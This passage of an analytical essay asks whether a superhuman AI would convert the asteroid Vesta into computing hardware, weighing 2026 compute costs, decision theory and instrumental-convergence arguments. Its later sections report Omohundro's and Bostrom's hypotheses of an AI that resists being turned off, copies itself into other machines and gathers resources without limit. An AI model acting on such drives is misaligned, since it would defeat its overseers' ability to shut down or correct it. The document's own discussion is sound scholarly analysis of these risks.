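| Navier–Stokes (September) | 88 hours, plus 17 for checking | 130 billion | About $6.5 million |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | About six weeks | Not published | Unknown |

Neither Alpöge nor Anthropic has published how much computing the Riemann proof took. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) guesses that it took at least 1,000 times as much as a smaller mathematical result of its author's own, which cost $1,300 in subscriptions and extra usage. That would put the Riemann proof at $1.3 million or more. The guess is based mainly on the size of the output, which included a draft of over 250,000 pages.

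The proof's length may also be a poor measure of how hard it was to find. Alpöge expected others to simplify it greatly, and within five days there was a version of 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions by computer (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Mathematicians now have to understand the proof, and a larger computer may not help them much. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician who had checked the code with Claude's help, told the Associated Press that he did not understand the proof yet (*Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*).

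### The same work on Vesta

A language model performs about two operations per token for every parameter it uses. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI has not published how many its internal model uses, but if we assume 500 billion at a time, the model needs about 10¹² operations per token. The 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would then have taken about 1.3 × 10²³ operations. At peak speed, the world's AI chips in March 2026 could have performed that many in about three seconds.

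The true figure was probably higher, because this sum leaves out the text the agents read, the programs they ran, and the time chips spend waiting for data from memory. The price gives another estimate, which includes some of these omissions. At $2 an hour, $6.5 million would rent an H100 for about three million hours, long enough to perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations at full speed. The world's AI chips could perform that many in ten minutes.

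With chips no more efficient than an H100, solid Vesta could do between 50 and 9,000 times as much work as this every second, and swarm Vesta could do between 50 billion and 8 trillion times as much. Even if OpenAI trained the model with 100 times the computing it used for GPT-4, swarm Vesta could perform that many operations in two billionths of a second.

But swarm Vesta could not have found the proof that quickly, because much of the work had to happen in sequence. Each of the 10,000 agents wrote about 13 million tokens one after another, at roughly 41 a second. A single agent at that speed would have needed a century to write the whole swarm's tokens. A million agents would not necessarily have finished in 53 minutes, because the agents working on Navier–Stokes used the solution to the easier problem, which had taken 50 hours.

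A larger objection is that these problems were all solvable. Judging difficulty only from successes would underestimate it, and AI companies report their failures much less fully than their successes. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which nobody had made progress on the main result for at least a decade, and put the cost of each at under $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. More than half of the tokens in OpenAI's September effort went to problems other than Navier–Stokes, and the company announced no solution to the remaining prize problems.

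OpenAI manuscripts released in October give some idea of the failure rate. Retraction Watch reported that they contained solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had tried about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt. If each attempt used a similar amount of computing, including the failures would multiply the computing per success by about 11. Swarm Vesta's advantage is so large that including failures would make little difference unless there were billions of them for every success.

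Failure rates are little guide to the problems that remain unsolved, though. A failed attempt shows only that one method did not work with a given amount of computing. The problem might need twice as much, or a new idea, or, like the later busy beaver numbers, more than any physical computer could provide. Navier–Stokes took 4,200 times as many tokens as the zeta result. It would take between five and six more increases of that size to reach a problem that kept swarm Vesta running for a year. Mathematics certainly contains such problems, but nobody has identified one whose answer would be worth turning an asteroid into computers.

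The token counts also leave out the work of earlier mathematicians, which Claude and OpenAI's agents could use without having to redo it. If 1,000 mathematicians had each spent a 30-year career on the Riemann hypothesis, their brains would have performed about 10²⁷ operations, using the central estimate of 10¹⁵ a second and counting every hour of the day. That is several thousand times the lower estimate for Navier–Stokes, but solid Vesta could perform that many operations in about a second.

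Expert guesses about difficulty have been unreliable even for the most closely studied problem in mathematics. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Skilled forecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. The people who chose the hypothesis for the computronium story had good reason to think it extremely hard, but they couldn't have known how much computing it would take.

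So the story's first assumption was wrong, at least for its own example. This does not make such an AI safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", according to Understanding AI. If a few weeks of work in data centres can settle the hypothesis, an AI may become very capable long before it has any use for turning an asteroid into computing hardware.

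### Why cheaper computing leads to more of it

These results were cheap, but they have not led AI companies to buy fewer chips. In August, OpenAI solved ten old problems for less than $20,000 in total. In September, it spent perhaps 300 times that on a single problem. OpenAI still had interesting problems left to solve, and its first success made harder ones look worth attempting.

The economist William Stanley Jevons described the same pattern in *The Coal Question* in 1865. Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal needed for each ton of iron by more than two-thirds, yet their total coal use rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863 because more people bought iron as it became cheaper. Economists call such extra use the rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when it is large enough to raise total consumption.

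Whether this happens depends on how strongly buyers respond to the price. Suppose the computing needed for each result falls by a factor of f, and the price falls by the same factor. If people then order f^ε times as many results, where ε is the price elasticity of demand, total computing changes by a factor of f^(ε−1). If the price falls tenfold and ε is 0.5, people order about three times as many results and total computing falls by about two-thirds. If ε is 1.5, they order about 32 times as many, and total computing roughly triples.

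AI has so far followed the pattern of Scottish iron-making, which used more coal in total even as each ton of iron needed less. The capacity of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the computing needed for a fixed result fell to perhaps an eighth. If the chips were equally busy throughout, they could have produced around 20 times as many of the same results. People also moved on to harder work, such as running thousands of agents for days.

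Demand need not keep responding this way. When food becomes cheaper, well-fed people spend the savings on something else. Spending on chess computers fell after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, although faster machines would still have played better. A rebound requires people who want something they could not afford at the old price. A strong rebound in a market with many such people is weak evidence about a single superhuman AI, which might have many unmet wants or none.

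### What the money is for

Investors are betting that demand will keep growing. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, for data centres that would draw roughly 30 gigawatts. A year later, in the same week as the Riemann announcement, Anthropic raised a record $81 billion in its first public sale of shares, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the Associated Press reported. These figures reflect how much people expect customers to pay, but those expectations can be wrong, and companies can renegotiate or cancel their plans. Thirty gigawatts is only about 1/13,000 of the power that solid Vesta could use at 300 kelvin.

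Altman gave a reason for building on this scale in a September 2025 blog post, *Abundant Intelligence*. He wrote that with 10 gigawatts of computing, AI might work out how to cure cancer or provide a personal tutor for every student on Earth. If computing stayed scarce, people would have to choose between the two. Altman argued that nobody wants to make that choice, so he proposed building enough for both, and eventually a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week.

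This is a good argument for having more computing than people had in 2025, provided the two projects would work. The tutoring figure looks reasonable. Suppose a tutor writes as fast as one of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents, and each token takes 10¹² operations. Tutoring 1.5 billion students for eight hours a day would then take an average of about 2 × 10²² operations per second. Epoch AI estimates that chips with a peak speed of 3 × 10²² operations per second draw a little over 10 gigawatts. In practice the chips would run below their peak speed, so the project might need several times as much power.

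The cancer figure is harder to judge because nobody knows how much thinking a cure would take, or whether the main shortage is of thinking rather than of experiments and patients to test treatments on. By early 2026 the world's AI chips already drew more than 10 gigawatts, although people used them mostly for things other than cancer research.

Altman's argument supports a larger supply of computing power, but not endless growth. If two projects need 10 gigawatts each, 20 gigawatts are enough for both. Demand would reach Vesta's scale only if people kept adding projects of similar value. At one new gigawatt a week, it would take about 7,700 years to install as much power as solid Vesta could use.

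### Plans for computing in space

Some companies already want to put data centres in space. In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan to put its AI chips on solar-powered satellites linked by lasers, starting with two test satellites by early 2027. Google estimated that in the right orbit a solar panel could be up to eight times as productive as on the ground, because it would be in sunlight almost all the time. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. In its application, the company called this a first step towards a civilization that could harness the Sun's full power.

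These machines would have the same heat problem as swarm Vesta. At 300 kelvin, each gigawatt of computing would need roughly a square kilometre of flat radiator, even radiating from both sides.

In a more ambitious proposal quoted by the British writer Warren Ellis, an unnamed author expects robots to mine the Moon within a few decades, build chip factories there and tile its surface with graphics chips. The "very conservative" version uses half the surface for chips and solar panels. The author predicts that this would provide a billion times the computing power of Colossus, a large data centre built by Elon Musk's company xAI, rising to a trillion times as chips improve.

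Sunlight on the Moon could not power a billion copies of Colossus with present chips. Half of the Moon's surface receives about 6.5 × 10¹⁵ watts of sunlight on average. If Colossus draws about 250 megawatts, that would power 26 million copies if solar panels converted all the light into electricity. Panels that converted a fifth of it could power about five million. With those panels, chips would have to become about 200 times more efficient for the Moon to match the computing power of a billion copies.

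Covering half the Moon with sheets like those of swarm Vesta would take about one 14-millionth of Vesta's mass. An asteroid a little over two kilometres across could supply that much, so even this proposal requires far less than a planet's worth of computronium.

Ellis places it beside a passage from Charles Stross's 2005 novel *Accelerando*, in which Manfred wants to dismantle the Moon and Mars for computronium. Manfred measures the solar system by how much computing each milligram does and regards any matter that isn't thinking as idle. The real plans have the narrower purpose of providing a steadier supply of energy for computing that companies expect to sell anyway. A company would stop launching satellites if customers stopped paying or power on the ground became cheaper.

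### A century of growth, and what it would be for

The astronomer Greg Laughlin and three colleagues projected the growth of computing much further, in a working paper summarised by Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021). They estimated that computers then used about 2 × 10⁻⁷ of the energy the Earth receives from the Sun. They also treated the biosphere as a computer, since every organism copies the information in its DNA. They estimated that it performed around a million times as much computation as all machines and was about ten times as efficient. They calculated that if computing kept growing exponentially, its power needs would exceed the biosphere's in roughly a century.

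Centauri Dreams gives the same date for the point at which computing would need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, about 10¹⁷ watts. To reach that level by then from 2 × 10⁻⁷ of it, computing's power use would have to grow by about 17 per cent a year, doubling every four and a half years. Plants capture only about a thousandth of the sunlight, so at that rate computing would pass the biosphere's energy use some 45 years before it needed all the sunlight, and the two dates could not coincide.

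The same growth would make Vesta necessary fairly soon. The sunlight reaching Earth carries about 250 times the power solid Vesta could use, and another century of growth would raise computing's power use to swarm Vesta's 3.5 × 10²³ watts. Laughlin and colleagues argued instead that an AI would have to become superhuman, and change civilization, before the energy ran short. They also calculated that computers could become more than ten million times as efficient, so the amount of computing could grow a great deal without using more power.

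A reader commenting on the Centauri Dreams article asked what all this computing would be for. The reader suggested that a nineteenth-century economist could have used the same method to advise the government to train many more blacksmiths, because growing transport and construction would need ever more horseshoes and nails. Transport kept growing, but cars and lorries met the demand without horseshoes.

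Even a correct forecast of demand would only show what people will pay for, including advertising, failed attempts, and rival companies solving the same problem twice. For example, OpenAI began its work on Navier–Stokes because it had heard that others had solved a similar problem. A second solution was less urgent for the world than for OpenAI.

Total demand is the number of users multiplied by the computing each one uses. The number of users can grow indefinitely only if the population does. If each of the world's eight billion people kept one AI agent working day and night, with the speed and computing needs assumed for the tutors, the agents would together need about 3 × 10²³ operations per second. That is eight times what the world's AI chips could do in March 2026 and about 1/4,000 of what solid Vesta could do.

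Any further growth would have to come from more computing per person. If every person kept 10,000 agents running, the number OpenAI ran for a few days in September 2026, together they would need nearly three times the capacity of solid Vesta. Ordinary human demand could therefore conceivably fill an asteroid-sized computer kept in one piece, but it would use only about one part in 340 million of swarm Vesta's capacity.

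## When further thinking stops being worth its cost

A rational AI would at some point stop thinking and act, even if more thought would still improve its decision a little, because thinking takes time and energy that have other uses. Decision theory gives a rule for finding that point. Whether the rule justifies building a computer the size of the asteroid Vesta depends on how much a better decision is worth and how much time and energy the computing takes.

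### The value of a computation

In 1952 the statistician I. J. Good described two kinds of rationality. An agent with the first kind makes the choice that decision theory recommends, however much work it takes to find. An agent with the second kind also counts the cost of that work. Good later suggested using this idea to decide which moves a chess program should examine. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, turned it into a measure called the expected value of computation, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald used a similar one in a program for the board game Othello. It is the expected improvement in the decision, minus the cost of the computing and the delay:

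value = E[U(best action afterwards)] − U(best action now) − cost

Here U is the expected benefit of an action, and E is an average over the results the computation might have.

Horvitz and colleagues gave the example of a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. If her lungs are failing, she needs a ventilator at once. If not, the ventilator could keep her in hospital for a long time and put her at risk of pneumonia. A computer can work out the probability that her lungs are failing from her symptoms, but a full calculation takes time.

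Suppose an unnecessary ventilator does 3 units of harm, and withholding a necessary one does 7. The doctors should then use the ventilator if the probability of failure is above 30 per cent. Their current estimate is 50 per cent, so if they act now they will use it, with an expected harm of 1.5 units. If the full calculation is equally likely to give 20 or 80 per cent, it reduces the expected harm to 1 unit, because they would leave the ventilator off at 20 per cent. If each minute of delay does a tenth of a unit of harm, this half-unit reduction justifies waiting only if the calculation takes less than five minutes.

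But if the full calculation will give either 40 or 60 per cent, the doctors will use the ventilator either way. The calculation would improve their estimate without changing the treatment, so it is worth nothing, and a larger computer would not help.

A small computation can be worthless even when a larger one is valuable, because changing a decision often takes several results. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) proves that an agent which looks only one computation ahead never continues when it should stop, but can stop too early. So even if one more chip would not change an AI's decision, a planet-sized computer might still be worth building.

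Hay and colleagues also proved that a rational agent performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. The value of perfect information is how much better the decision would be if the agent knew how every option would turn out.

Suppose a decision had $100 trillion at stake, roughly a year's output of the world economy. At the H100 rental price of $2 an hour, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, so the limit is 3.6 × 10³² operations. Solid Vesta could perform that many in three and a half days, and swarm Vesta in a third of a millisecond. If computing cost a trillionth as much, the limit would be a trillion times higher, and the swarm could work on the decision for ten years before reaching it.

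Choosing what to compute also takes computing, and *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* warns that it may take an extremely large amount. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) nevertheless applies this approach to language models, and *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) borrows it for agents that operate software, noting that more computation is "not an objective in itself".

### How much computing is worth buying

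An AI that can choose how much computing to buy should continue until the next operation costs as much as it is worth. Suppose returns are logarithmic, as they roughly were in several of the fields that people have measured. Then n operations bring a benefit of a log₁₀ n, where a is the value of a tenfold increase. If each operation costs c, the best amount is

n = a/(c ln 10)

If each tenfold increase in computing is worth a fixed amount a, the AI should spend a/ln 10, or about 43 per cent of a, whatever computing costs. If a tenfold increase is worth $1 million, it should spend $434,000. At the H100 price, that buys 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which all the world's AI chips in March 2026 could do in about 40 seconds. If computing cost a trillionth as much, the AI should still spend $434,000, but that would buy 1.6 × 10³⁶ operations, which swarm Vesta could do in about a second and a half.

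So with logarithmic returns, halving the price of computing doubles the amount an AI uses, but that amount never becomes unlimited. Better software increases the benefit without changing the best number of operations. A program that gets the same result with a tenth of the operations adds the constant *a* to the benefit.

The best amount of computing depends on how the benefit grows with it. If n units of computing cost c each and bring a benefit of bn^α, with α between 0 and 1, the best amount is (αb/c)^(1/(1−α)), and it is worth spending more in total as computing gets cheaper. Total spending should instead fall with the price if computing only reduces an error that cannot fall below zero.

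| How the benefit grows | Operations used if the price falls tenfold | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of n | 10 times as many | Unchanged |
| Square root of n | 100 times as many | 10 times as much |
| Error falls as n^−0.05, as in training language models | 9 times as many | 10% less |
| Error falls as 1/√n, as in random sampling | 4.6 times as many | 54% less |
| A job of fixed size | No change | 90% less |

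Delay can matter more than the price of computing. Suppose a computer performs s operations per second, and each second of delay costs d. If the benefit after t seconds is a log₁₀(st), the best time to stop is t = a/(d ln 10), which does not depend on the computer's speed. An AI running on swarm Vesta should therefore think for as long as one running on all of March 2026's chips, but it would gain 13.4a more. If a is $1 million, the swarm adds $13.4 million to the value of each decision. That would hardly justify converting an asteroid for one decision, but it might if the AI had a trillion such decisions to make.

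If the computer already exists and would otherwise stand idle, further thinking only uses energy and wears out the hardware. If returns were logarithmic and thinking used up nothing, the AI would never have a reason to stop. Horvitz and colleagues suggested that agents could use idle time to study the kinds of problem they expect to face. But keeping a computer busy doesn't show that it was worth building. Before converting Vesta, an AI would have to count everything the project would use up, including the chance to make something else from the asteroid, whereas afterwards it would only have to count the energy and wear from running the computer.

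### Missing data and slow experiments

These formulas assume that more thinking keeps helping. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", as economists ask about returns to labour or land. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei lists five things that could limit an AI however intelligent it was: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the unpredictability of some systems, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. A lack of data already limits particle physicists, who have many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them.

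A lack of data can limit an estimate however much computing power is available. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time. After 200 tosses, a simple eighteenth-century rule for estimating that figure will typically be off by about 3 percentage points. Swarm Vesta could do no better with the same tosses unless it knew something else about the coin, such as its shape. Reducing the error to 0.3 points would take 20,000 tosses.

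The AI researcher François Chollet made a broader version of this argument in a 2017 essay. He wrote that a mind's surroundings limit its intelligence, so improving the brain alone is like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more. Yudkowsky answered in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that needing some experience does not mean needing a lot. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero took three days to teach itself to play Go far better than any human, without studying human games. This is a good reply for Go, where a computer can create its own experience because it knows the rules exactly, but it is weaker for medicine because nobody can write down all the rules of a human body.

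Better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose exactly one of a million chemicals kills a certain bacterium. Testing them one at a time would take about 500,000 tests on average. If the chemicals don't interfere with one another, an experimenter can test half of them as a mixture, then half of the remaining candidates, and so on, and find the right one in 20 tests. Coming up with this method takes almost no computing, and no amount of further thinking can guarantee success in 19 tests, because 19 tests with two possible results each can distinguish only 524,288 cases.

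Designing experiments is usually harder than this, and Amodei thinks more intelligence would help a great deal. He estimates that biology has about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, and that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei expects intelligence to overcome many of the other limits over time, perhaps by replacing slow animal experiments with faster laboratory ones.

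Even so, the slowest part of a project can hold back the rest. Thorstad points out that if only nine-tenths of a process can run faster, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. If a share p of the work runs s times as fast, the whole runs 1/(1 − p + p/s) times as fast. With p at nine-tenths, thinking 100 times faster makes the project 9.2 times as fast. Thinking 25 trillion times faster makes it almost exactly ten times as fast, so nearly all of the gain comes long before the computer is as large as Vesta.

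Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster, progress in AI might speed up only 50-fold. By the same formula, about 2 per cent of the work would still go at its old speed, so even infinitely fast researchers could speed up progress only 53-fold.

This calculation assumes that the slow part stays slow. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argued that a rational AI would put its effort into whatever was holding it back. Most laboratories close at night, which suggests that human thinking, rather than equipment, limits their research. In particle physics and astronomy, by contrast, researchers schedule every minute on the instruments. An AI that thought very fast would have a strong reason to build faster instruments, though Yudkowsky accepted that building them takes longer than rewriting a program. Such an AI might get more from turning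 Vesta into telescopes or laboratories than into computronium.

### Planning for an unpredictable world

A huge computer may add little to long-range planning, partly because surprises accumulate. If each month brings a one in ten chance of an unforeseeable event that ruins the plan, even a flawless two-year plan has only an 8 per cent chance of surviving. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, reject the idea that an AI could take over the world by planning many moves ahead, as if playing three-dimensional chess.

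Planning for every case in advance is worthwhile only if the AI must make an early choice that it cannot reverse, and if the best choice depends on what happens much later. Otherwise, the AI can plan a month at a time and wait to see what happens. If ten different things might happen each month, this takes only 240 plans over the two years, while planning for every case takes 10²⁴. Swarm Vesta could make all 10²⁴ in about a second if each plan took 10¹² operations, but the AI would use only one. The AI might also be able to prevent some surprises, which would make long plans more useful without any extra computing.

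### Whether thinking is what holds progress back

People who disagree about the value of more thinking often disagree about what drives technology. Some believe human minds are the main limit on progress, so once machines think better than people, progress will accelerate until the economy doubles in months or weeks. Others see minds as one part of a system that also includes tools, mines, factories and power stations. Human brains are no larger than they were 20,000 years ago, yet people can do far more because they have built up tools and knowledge.

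Supporters of the second view also point out that machines have far surpassed people at arithmetic since about 1950, while world economic growth slowed from over 5 per cent a year in the 1960s to about 3 per cent in the 2010s. This slow growth is weak evidence about a superhuman AI, because people still had to do most of the other work. By the formula for partly accelerated projects, machines have a modest effect until they can do nearly all the tasks.

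Thorstad expects progress to slow because researchers make the easiest discoveries first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. In the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving at the same pace only because companies spent much more on research. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same trend, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

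This is a good argument against runaway growth but not against large computers, because an AI that had solved the easy problems would have a reason to buy more hardware for the harder ones.

Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor. The reaction dies out if each splitting atom causes, on average, less than one other atom to split, and keeps growing if that average is even slightly above one. With logarithmic returns, an AI's self-improvement would die out even sooner than in Naam's example. An AI that put a million units of work into improving itself would gain 6 units of ability, and adding those 6 units to the work would raise the gain only to 6.000003.

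Yudkowsky doubted that returns were this poor, because the brains of human ancestors grew about fourfold and evolution did not need ten times as long for each new stage. He called this comparison "incredibly oversimplified". It also covers only two doublings in brain size, while swarm Vesta would be 44 doublings beyond the AI chips of March 2026.

Yudkowsky also argued that matching human science would take less computing power than a simple count of brain signals suggests. That count puts humanity at about 10²⁶ operations per second, but most people are not scientists, and scientists sleep, spend years learning what others already know, and share ideas through slow speech. He suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing to match the part of this total that advances science, and he expected better algorithms to matter more than faster hardware. If he was right,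 an AI could far surpass human science without turning any planets or asteroids into computronium.

### More speed, more minds and more intelligence

Extra computing can make an AI faster, allow more copies of it to run, or make it more intelligent. Hutter (2012) separated these effects in *Can Intelligence Explode?* by imagining a society of minds in a simulated world. If the minds and their world speed up equally, the inhabitants notice no difference, except that everything outside seems to slow down. If the computer runs more minds at the same speed, no individual mind becomes more intelligent. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than a single ant, but Hutter saw no clear link between the number of individuals involved in a decision and its quality.

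Speeding up a mind but not its surroundings gives it longer to consider each observation, which should improve its decisions up to a point. It also gives the mind less new information for each hour it spends thinking. If it thinks a million times faster than a person, a one-day experiment will seem to take about 2,700 years.

A 1999 chess game gives some evidence about how much adding more minds helps. Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. The team played much better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that people combine their thinking badly because they can only talk, while AIs could copy skills and whole trains of thought to one another. He later added that Kasparov had been able to read the team's discussions, which makes the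 game much weaker evidence.

Intelligence may have a maximum. Hutter measures it by how well an agent achieves its goals across a wide range of environments, giving simpler ones more weight. The score runs from 0 to 1, and his ideal agent, AIXI, has the highest score possible. A real computer can approach that score but never reach it. In noughts and crosses, perfect play takes hardly any computing, and a larger machine adds nothing. In the world as a whole, nobody knows how much better than humans an agent could do. Hutter doubted that people were close to the maximum, though he could not rule it out.

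### How each side reads the progress of 2026

Both sides can cite what AI achieved in 2026. People who expect high returns to thinking can point to the proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes result. In 2013, Yudkowsky named theoretical mathematics as a field where only the speed of researchers' thinking limited progress, and AI has since solved problems there much sooner than experts expected. The 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes also shared useful findings as they went, which is some evidence that AIs can combine their efforts well.

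People who expect bottlenecks can reply that mathematics is the most favourable case, because it needs no laboratory, patients or new measurements, and a computer can check a proof. The record in biology is more mixed. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that if an AI could predict the structure of proteins by thinking alone, machines that build things molecule by molecule might follow very soon. By 2021 AlphaFold could predict most protein shapes well, after learning from examples that laboratories had already measured, but no such machines had appeared by late 2026. This suggests that solving one problem by computing can leave much slower work to do, though it does not refute Yudkowsky, because designing a working machine out of proteins is harder than predicting a protein's shape.

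Much of the argument in 2026 is about training data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* suggests that a data shortage could slow AIs that build their own successors, and that this might be good. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of examples of people doing every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but probably would not stop it from accelerating.

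The time each round of improvement takes is another limit. According to Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), AI could grow towards infinite ability in a finite time only if that time shrank rapidly towards zero. Rewriting a program might take seconds, but building hardware takes longer. Even if machines could dig and build as fast as solar energy allowed, one square kilometre of sheet would take about six months to grow into swarm Vesta.

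## Goals and rivalries that make more computing worth having

An AI could want a planet-sized computer even if the extra thinking gained it almost nothing, as long as it lost even less by using the planet. This is why some writers expect nearly any goal to lead a superhuman AI to gather computing power without limit. Their argument is strong for AIs that have open-ended goals or rivals, but much weaker for an AI that has a limited job or counts using matter as a loss.

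### Why so many goals seem to call for computing

The American computer scientist Omohundro (2008) imagined a robot built only to play chess. Unless its designers took special care, he wrote, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and try to acquire resources regardless of anyone else's safety. It would do this without malice, because being turned off would stop it from winning games and more hardware would probably help it win more.

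Omohundro (2007) had already listed four drives he expected in any AI able to improve itself: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. He thought efficiency would lead such an AI to compress its data, build structures precise to the atom and compute reversibly, which is close to a description of computronium.

An article on Omohundro's website, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), adds a rule for dividing up resources. An agent should keep moving resources to whichever part of itself gains most from them, until one more unit would benefit every part equally. This rule limits computing as well as encouraging it, because the agent should build another telescope instead of another processor once the telescope would help more.

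The best-known version of the argument, in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), combines two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant AI might care only about counting grains of sand. The instrumental convergence thesis is that a few things help with so many different goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's examples are survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

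Bostrom expected an agent to value extra intelligence very highly if its goals were fairly unbounded and it could become the first superintelligence. He did not think more intelligence was always worth having, though. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own, and one that has to spend resources on intelligence may prefer less. A sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its own brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock.

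He was less cautious about resources. He thought it would be a mistake to expect a superintelligence without competitors to stop at a modest amount, because with good enough technology matter and energy can serve almost any goal. The AI could use them to run faster or for longer, back itself up or build defences. Self-copying space probes would also let it gather resources with very little effort, since one successful launch could eventually reach much of the universe. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet might turn other worlds into computers to work out how best to use that planet.

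So the argument assumes that the AI will act on even a small gain and that the matter has no better use, including being left as it is. Energy would be a minor obstacle for an AI that already had the machinery, since swarm Vesta would need only about eight hours to collect as much energy as its construction used.

### A theorem about unused matter

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives part of this argument a mathematical form. Its model divides the universe into regions, and an agent's actions in each region can use up or produce resources. The agent scores each region's final state and chooses the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if it gives every possible final state there the same score.

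They call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it gives back everything it borrows and produces something extra. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. Suppose the agent is indifferent to Vesta and a cheap lunch there would provide useful resources. Let U₁ be the highest total utility it can get elsewhere with those resources, and U₀ the highest it can get without them. If U₁ is greater than U₀, every optimal plan uses Vesta, because any plan that leaves Vesta alone gets at most U₀.

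The result also covers an agent that cares a little about Vesta. If Vesta's state can change the agent's score by at most Δu, the agent will still use the asteroid whenever U₁ exceeds U₀ + Δu. A mild preference for leaving Vesta untouched would therefore not protect the asteroid from an AI with a lot to gain.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrated this with a toy universe in which every region is a row of m bits. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit to get one unit of energy and spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1. If the regions it cares about contain at least m zeros, the agent burns every bit in the region it doesn't care about, except perhaps one.

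If there are too few zeros to change, the theorem no longer implies that the agent will burn every bit in the unwanted region. Suppose that region has 1,000 bits, but there are only ten zeros to change elsewhere. Burning ten bits is then enough, and the agent gains nothing from burning the other 990. It might still burn them, because it loses nothing by doing so.

The model also assumes that its agent knows the best plan from the start, so more computing could not improve the agent's choice. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggested that a model of agents with limited reasoning might reveal a reason to acquire computing power, and said their own model could represent this only crudely. The theorem therefore supports the claim that an indifferent AI with enough left to do would use Vesta for something, which could equally be a factory or a power station as a computer.

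### Goals with and without a stopping point

An AI that wants as many digits of π as possible has an open-ended goal that it pursues directly by computing. Making as many paperclips as possible is also an open-ended goal, but computing helps with it only indirectly. The asteroid Vesta has enough mass for about 10²³ one-gram paperclips, but none of that material is available for paperclips while it is in use as a processor.

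Bostrom argued that an AI told to make 32 paperclips might not stop once it had made them. It could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there were 32 and that each met the specification. Each check would add much less to its expected score than the one before, but an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected score would keep checking as long as doing so had no relevant downside and no other action scored higher.

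Suppose the AI starts with a 1 per cent chance of having made a mistake, and each of those checks misses 1 per cent of mistakes. If the checks are independent, each clean result cuts the remaining chance of a mistake about a hundredfold. But the checks may share a weakness, such as a faulty camera or a wrong idea of what a paperclip is. The last column assumes that one mistake in a million is of a kind that every check misses.

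| Clean checks | Doubt if checks are independent | Doubt if they share a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 50 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 99 million |
| 10 | 1 in 10²² | 1 in 100 million |

If a check took 10¹⁵ operations, about a second's work for a human brain, one H100 chip could do all ten checks in five seconds. Swarm Vesta could do about 10²¹ checks a second, but if the checks shared a weakness, the doubt would stay at one in 100 million. To reduce it further, the AI would need a different kind of check, such as one using a new camera or a set of scales, which would take far less material than an asteroid.

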